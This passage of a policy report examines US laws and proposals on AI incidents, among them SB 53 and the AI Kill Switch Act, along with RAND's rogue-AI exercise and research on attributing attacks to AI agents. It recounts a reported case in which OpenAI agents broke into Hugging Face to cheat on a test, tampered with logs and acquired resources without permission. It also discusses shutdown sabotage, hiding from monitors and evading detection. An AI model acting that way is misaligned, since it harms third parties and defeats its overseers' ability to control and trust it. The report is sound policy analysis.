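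A small state office could receive hundreds of minor reports, and companies might test their models less thoroughly to avoid finding anything reportable. Arnold and Llerena recognise this danger and suggest setting minimum standards for testing and letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. They also think many incidents don't need urgent deadlines. These proposals seem reasonable if the form takes an hour to complete, but not if it requires a full forensic report.

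OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The request is some evidence that large developers could accept a wider definition, although a stricter law would also bind OpenAI's competitors.

Under New York's law, a large developer may still argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm. That argument need not succeed, and a developer could probably have made it without this provision. But the word "factor" could include causes that are neither people nor organisations, and the law doesn't task its new office with checking such claims.

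### How California investigated anyway

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, investigated the intrusion under older laws. He subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued it on 16 November, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The suit relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Bonta alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

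If those figures are right, an investigation found about three times as many incidents as voluntary disclosure had. This approach also has limits. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and pay penalties, so his investigators need to show what the company did wrong. They may also learn why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but they don't have to explain it to other companies running similar models.

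Bonta accused OpenAI of stonewalling the investigation, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

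### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act is the proposal in Congress that deals most directly with an AI system out of control. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Two years earlier, California considered a similar requirement in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

The draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, the last day of the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. The drafters therefore could not have designed this text around the case, although the sponsors cited the break-in when they introduced the bill.

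The bill would initially cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and that offer such a system to others, for example as an online service. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, would update these definitions every year.

Companies would have to be able to cut off individual users, stop a model from running and shut it down completely. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Any of the following would count, if it happened outside structured testing:

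- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario". Examples include changing safety restrictions without permission and gaining access to its own weights.

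Only one of these triggers requires harm, so a model that hid a minor action from a monitor could in principle cause a covered incident. The state laws, by contrast, require death, injury, enormous losses or evidence of greater catastrophic risk.

The loss-of-control trigger depends on the system's goal, whereas the federal definition of a control incident depends on the system's actions. The trigger could therefore exclude the payroll agent, even if its developer and operator were large enough for the bill to cover. The agent was pursuing its assigned goal, and only its method was unauthorised. An official could try to describe the method as a separate goal ("get into the supplier's server"), but then almost any misstep would count as loss of control.

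It is also unclear whether the bill would cover the Hugging Face intrusion. The draft excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming (deliberately trying to expose a system's weaknesses) as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents were no longer in one once they had reached the internet. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's test was still running during the attack. CISA could not fix this in its annual update, which covers companies and technology but not incidents. Congress should make clear that the exclusion ends when a system affects anyone outside the test.

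Under the draft, the Secretary of Homeland Security would decide whether a covered incident had occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom could veto the decision. Commerce oversees NIST, which has a centre that tests AI models, and the intelligence director could contribute evidence about foreign attackers. The draft gives no role to the FBI, although the bureau leads investigations of significant cyber incidents.

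The Secretary could then order the company to take proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If CISA did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

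### Receiving a report, ordering a shutdown, determining the cause

Debates about these laws often confuse three powers: receiving reports, ordering a shutdown, and determining the cause. An office that receives a report may be unable to question the company that sent it. An official with the power to order a shutdown can stop the harm without learning what caused it. To determine the cause, an agency needs access to evidence and a duty to reach a conclusion.

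| Text | Receive a report | Order a shutdown | Determine the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes | No | No, but the office can make rules requiring more information after an incident |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Yes | No | No, but outside auditors will check large developers' compliance from 2028 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Yes | Yes | In part |

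Under the AI Kill Switch Act, CISA could issue subpoenas, take testimony under oath and investigate inside and outside the United States. This would fill a gap, because the FBI generally has to suspect a crime before it investigates, while CISA would need only a question about whether a covered incident had occurred.

CISA's duty to reach a conclusion would be narrower. The Secretary would have to decide whether an incident met the definition and describe that decision in a report to Congress. The definition covers conduct that a developer "or" operator did not intend. If a criminal used a company's model to attack hospitals, the attack might therefore qualify because the developer did not intend it, even though the criminal did. That is sensible for an emergency power, since shutting down the model could help whether or not a person intended the attack. But a finding that an incident was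 covered would not settle whether the AI system was the source of the attack or a person's tool. The bill also would not require a finding on why the system acted as it did.

### Why a shutdown order has to come after attribution

The Secretary could send a shutdown order only to "the covered entity at issue", so someone would first have to work out which company's AI system was responsible.

On 16 July, Hugging Face thought its attacker might be using either a commercial model or an open-weight one. If the bill had been law then and the Secretary had guessed that it was a commercial model from Anthropic, Anthropic's customers would have lost service and OpenAI's agents would have been unaffected. No company could have switched off every copy of an open-weight model. The companies identified the source on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended.

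Officials may need to identify the model as well as the company. OpenAI was running several models, so an order to shut down the wrong one would leave the attack going, while an order to shut down all of them would cut off hundreds of millions of people who had nothing to do with it. Officials would also need some confidence that the harm came from a model. If an outsider had stolen OpenAI's passwords and was running ordinary hacking software from its servers, shutting down the models would not stop the attack.

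However, officials can issue the order before they have a full explanation. They need to know the company and the model, but not the model's motive. The power would be most useful in an attack that lasted for weeks, or when a company knew that its system was responsible and refused to act. It would have helped very little with a break-in that lasted a weekend. The subpoenas might have helped more if CISA had used them to trace the attacker's servers.

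### The case for the bill and the objections

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors argue that no law requires companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems and that the government needs a clear procedure for ordering a shutdown. Their best evidence comes from June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it had to suspend access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. The bill would let officials choose a milder step, such as slowing a model down or suspending particular accounts.

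The main practical objection is that a sudden shutdown could harm the model's other users. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) pointed out that it could interrupt businesses that depend on the model unless they keep a substitute ready. A hospital that uses the model to schedule operations could suffer more from the order than from the incident. The draft partly addresses this by requiring the Secretary, when writing the rules, to consider the danger to critical infrastructure and the option of moving users to a backup or an earlier model.

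The bill also depends heavily on CISA, even though the agency has lost staff. CISA would have 90 days to write the first rules and would need people who could examine an AI model's records. It has little experience forcing unwilling companies to hand over evidence, which the FBI does routinely. If Congress takes up the bill again, it should specify how CISA and the FBI would share an investigation.

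### Proposals pending in December 2026

Three broader proposals were pending in Congress in early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up testing of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. This blocking power is closer to a shutdown power than to a duty to determine what caused an incident.

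*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, explained that a July version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws on incident reporting, including those of California, New York and Illinois. It also warned that if a court struck down the federal requirements, the ban on state requirements might survive, leaving no compulsory reporting. The revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place.

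Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That requirement alone would not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI had not released the model that drove most of it.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, addresses uninstructed AI actions most directly. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The evaluators could see an agent's instructions and logs without waiting for a subpoena. The liability rule would also give developers a new reason to blame a hidden instruction or a careless customer, which would make the evaluators' access to independent evidence more important. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

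## Exercises and studies in which an AI system is the culprit

No US agency has publicly dealt with a deadly attack by an AI system that nobody controlled. The nearest substitute is an exercise that RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, ran four times in 2025. Players advised the president after a cyberattack of unknown origin, which turned out to have been carried out by AI agents acting on their own. They wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected. Other studies from 2025 and 2026 propose ways to prepare for such an attack, but most offer little help to officials who don't yet know whether an AI system is responsible.

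### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the same scenario over two months, beginning in spring 2025, each with different players. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. The players acted as members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group of the National Security Council, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

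The 50 participants were seven current or former senior decision-makers in government, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The third run had one official among its twelve players, and only the fourth consisted entirely of current and former officials. RAND invited participants from the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. That list does not include Justice and Homeland Security, which include the FBI and CISA, although their intelligence offices may have sent someone. The results are therefore better evidence of how people would use an attribution than of how they would produce one.

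The scenario had two turns. In turn 1, the players learned that a cyberattack had hit self-driving cars, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. The government was struggling to work out who was responsible.

In Turn 2, set a week later, the players received confirmation that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. By then the agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking control of factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

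### How the suspected culprit changed the response

In turn 1, players in every run debated who was behind the attack. Their preferred response and the role they wanted China to play depended on the answer.

| Suspected culprit | Preferred response | China's part |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and respond assertively, to forestall Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Adversary |
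| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

The players thought these responses were incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time. A wrong attribution could therefore start a conflict with the country whose help the United States most needed.

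Waiting for better evidence was also risky, so the players were under pressure to act before they had identified the attacker. They said that if they could not tell whether more attacks were coming, they would favour more aggressive responses and more preventive action, even if disruptive.

Some players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Players called these "no-regret" options, although isolating a data centre also cuts off its customers. Most of this work resembles the asset response that CISA leads, which doesn't depend on identifying a culprit.

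After the confirmation in turn 2, the players wanted to attack the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. In two of the runs, they also discussed what to tell the public. Some wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared this would wreck equipment the country needed.

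### What the players lacked

Smith and colleagues list many capabilities and plans that the players wanted, though RAND suggests only that these may be worth developing. For attribution, the players wanted to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, find out who had made or owned the attacking agents, and tell an accident from an intentional attack. They were unsure whether the government should build this expertise itself or rely on AI companies, which employ most of the specialists. They also expected to depend on the owners of the affected networks for evidence.

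The players had no list of the most vulnerable infrastructure to disconnect, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They doubted that the government could shut down selected machines without shutting down all of them. They also wanted the US and China to set up, before a crisis, a private channel for discussing rogue AI.

Smith and colleagues do not mention PPD-41, the FBI or CISA in their account of the exercise. The players may have discussed them without the notetakers recording it, or may have considered such details too minor for a cabinet-level meeting. Still, a group that wants faster attribution should first ask what the FBI can already do.

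RAND's next step was to run the scenario again with changes such as quick attribution or better-protected infrastructure. This is sensible because the first four runs did not show that quick attribution would have been enough to resolve the crisis. Many players thought that once a rogue AI agent had spread so widely, an effective response might be nearly impossible even if they knew the cause.

### What an exercise can show

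An exercise like this is a good way to learn how officials reason and which documents they lack. Different groups of players independently concluded that they could not choose a response without an attribution, which is decent evidence that a real cabinet would have the same difficulty. Within two hours, players also discovered that nobody had a list of systems to disconnect. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has run hundreds of such simulations, including these four.

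The exercise does not show how likely such an attack is, because RAND's researchers wrote its ending. They emphasised loss of control because it could cause very great harm, though they accepted that it was unclear how it would happen.

RAND's exercise also can't show how a real investigation would go. In turn 2, players received the attribution as a confirmed fact, so they never had to decide what to do if the FBI and the NSA disagreed. A real attribution would probably be uncertain, like the first one in the SolarWinds case, and an agency might dissent or an AI company might deny it.

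The players also knew the exercise was about advanced AI, so it was natural for them to suspect an AI agent. Officials facing a real attack would have no such hint, and in July 2026 many outside experts suspected a foreign government.

### The exercise and the events of July 2026

Nine months after RAND published its account, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The two cases have some similarities, but their differences matter more for planning.

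| | RAND's scenario | The Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 26 deaths in Los Angeles and disruption worldwide | No injuries. The agents took credentials, some internal data and private code. |
| Source identified | A week after turn 1 | Nine days after the break-in began |
| Who found the source | Not specified | OpenAI, using information from Hugging Face |
| Agents' activity by then | Still spreading | The break-in had been over for a week |
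| Operator | None known | OpenAI |
| Motive | Unknown | To cheat on a test |

RAND anticipated the most important feature of the July case: agents might attack a real target without anyone directing them to. But in its scenario nobody owned the agents or could switch them off, whereas OpenAI had records of what its agents had done and could stop using the model. The quickest way to learn the source in July was for two companies to compare evidence, which RAND's players couldn't do because no company operated the agents they faced.

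An exercise closer to the known cases would include an operator that was unsure whether its agents were responsible, or reluctant to say so. The players would then have to decide whether to trust its account, demand its logs or order it to stop, which are the decisions on which federal rules are least clear.

Attribution took about as long in both cases. The delay did little harm in July because the attack was small and already over. If the same agents had killed 26 people, the cabinet would have spent that week deciding whether to retaliate and against whom. RAND's scenario is therefore worth taking seriously, even if the captured factories seem far-fetched.

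### Telling an AI system from a person

Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), mostly from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, deal most directly with how to recognise an AI attacker. They use published incidents, tests of AI models and existing security tools to propose better ways to detect hacking agents. They also list six questions that investigators should be able to answer. The first is which activity comes from an agent and which is directed by a person, and the last is who is responsible and "under whose authority is this agent acting".

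Among other measures, Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose building decoy systems, known as honeypots, that attract AI agents and reveal that they are AI. A decoy could contain special characters that language models read differently from people, or a hidden instruction that only an AI would follow. It could also present more text than a person could read before responding. Analysts could measure how quickly the intruder replies and how it adapts after a command fails. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect that reliable identification will require several of these signs, and they warn that researchers have not tested most of the methods against advanced agents that try to avoid detection.

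Even a perfect test of this kind would answer only the first question, whether software was choosing the commands, and Hugging Face had already worked that out. A criminal's agent and an agent that nobody had instructed might both follow the same hidden instruction. A decoy could still provide a clue by showing what the intruder was looking for. An agent that ignored fake bank details and searched for the answers to a test would probably not be working for a thief.

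Mittelsteadt and colleagues also propose that AI agents dealing with critical infrastructure carry digital identifiers, which are credentials attached to an agent's traffic that others can verify. If an agent misused its permitted access, a hospital could use the identifier to trace the agent directly to its operator. Identifiers would probably be less useful against the payroll agent, which used someone else's password and would have had no reason to present its own credentials.

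Records from AI companies may also become less conclusive. Attackers can divide an operation among several companies' models so that no company sees the whole plan. In one experiment that Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite, splitting malicious programming tasks between two models raised the success rate to 43%, from 3% when the models worked separately. Anthropic could trace the 2025 espionage campaign because so much of it ran through Claude. If the same attackers had used four providers, each might have seen only harmless-looking requests, with no sign of who was combining them.

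### Warning signs that assume a known AI system

In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) adapt a method that intelligence agencies used in the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. All three work at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, and Kelly is a former FBI agent who also worked on the National Security Council staff. The paper is based mainly on four closed-door discussions with AI companies and researchers, and also on interviews and two tabletop exercises.

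The paper distinguishes an indicator, a behaviour that could signal a coming loss of control, from an indication, a documented case of that behaviour. Its seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour. The indications feed into a warning scale from 0 to 5, and the paper cites the federal severity schema as one of several models for the scale.

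This would help a company watch its own AI systems, but it would be much less useful to a victim who doesn't know whether a person or an AI system has broken in. For example, the signs of an AI system acquiring resources include unexpected network connections, unusual requests for permissions and attempts to copy data out, which are also signs of a human intruder.

The July case is also hard to place on the scale. Level 1 covers behaviour that appears only in research or controlled tests. Level 4's conditions include three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm and "widespread production incidents" (incidents involving AI systems in everyday use). OpenAI's agents acquired resources without permission, tampered with logs and cheated an automatic scorer, which could count as three indicators. But they were taking a test rather than doing everyday work, and it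 is unclear whether level 4 requires all of its conditions.

The scale depends on distinguishing tests from the real world, and the July agents crossed from a test into the real world. The paper came out in February 2026, before that happened, and stated that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control did not exist. It took no position on the current level.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, July 2025), examines weaknesses in how governments and companies would detect, escalate and contain such an incident. The report found that detection depended on tests before release and on monitoring by the developers, with little outside checking. It also identified the lack of agreed warning signs as a problem and found no clear threshold for declaring an emergency.

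Somani and colleagues recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition and on detection criteria. The federal definition of a control incident, published in October 2026, partly meets the first recommendation.

### Accidents and adversaries

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the incidents that people can still bring under control into two types. In an adversarial incident, an AI system intentionally tries to undermine human control. In an accidental one, people lose control for other reasons, such as many AI systems interacting too quickly for people to intervene. The framework implies that confusing the two could be dangerous even after everyone agrees that an AI system is responsible. It is conceptual and borrows from nuclear strategy, financial markets and power-grid safety.

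For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically and let people restart it soon afterwards, as stock exchanges do with trading when prices fall too fast. Against an adversarial system, Gruetzemacher recommends that officials impose increasingly severe restrictions, from isolating one system to shutting down power supplies, and keep each restriction in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

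If responders mistake an adversarial system's actions for an accident, they may restart the system too soon. OpenAI's experience shows the danger, since the company had resumed its tests only days before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

Yet it is debatable which of Gruetzemacher's labels fits those agents. They deliberately worked around OpenAI's controls, which sounds adversarial, but they did so to get a better score, and hundreds of them took part over several days. Gruetzemacher lists unplanned coordination among agents as a type of accident and accepts that some cases will overlap.

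Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside the framework and acknowledges that it does not explain how responders would tell the two types apart. This is a serious gap because the choice of response depends on the type. The framework also covers only cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, which probably excludes the July intrusion.

Even so, one of Gruetzemacher's milder examples, written two months before the intrusion, closely resembles it. In it, an agent in a data centre spreads software that exploits unknown flaws. The agent's developers notice and stop it, and they either end their tests of the model or move the tests somewhere more secure.

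### Who should decide that an AI system was responsible

Mittelsteadt and colleagues come closest to proposing a new body. Their Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange would be an industry-led group of AI developers, cloud companies and similar firms that would pool signs of attacks by AI agents, warn those at risk and help stop the attackers. It is modelled on the Global Signal Exchange, which Google launched in 2024 to share signs of fraud. That exchange has grown from 40 million signals to more than 700 million. Mittelsteadt and colleagues consider the United States the most natural government sponsor, but they also suggest a trusted smaller power or several governments together because of changes to American cybersecurity funding.

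Such an exchange, like CISA's existing partnership with AI companies, might have connected Hugging Face with OpenAI sooner. It would be less suited to judging the cause of an incident. In July, the member with the best evidence would have been the company whose agents had done the damage, and an industry group could not subpoena it. The exchange also could not easily see what an open-weight model was doing on a private computer.

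The other proposals rely more on existing authorities or leave the choice open. Somani and colleagues divide the work among AI developers, national AI safety institutes and "relevant government departments", and suggest that governments consider mandatory reporting. Gruetzemacher ties authority to severity. A circuit breaker would act automatically, but a nationwide power shutdown would need approval at the highest political level. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues point to a 2025 Senate bill that would have the Energy Department, a technical agency with no lead role under PPD-41, evaluate possible loss-of-control incidents. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) wants the federal government to build the capacity to manage AI incidents, but notes that the AI Action Plan leaves questions about authorities open.

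RAND's exercise supports leaving the overall attribution decision with the existing lead agencies, because players in turn 1 had to consider China, terrorists and an AI system at the same time. A body that specialised in AI could investigate only one of those possibilities well.

The existing agencies would still need help with the narrower question of whether an AI model's instructions and behaviour can explain an attack without a human attacker. NIST's testing centre could work on that if it had the operator's records, and an industry exchange could help find the operator. RAND could test this arrangement cheaply by rerunning turn 1 with the FBI suspecting China and the NIST centre suspecting an American company's AI agents.
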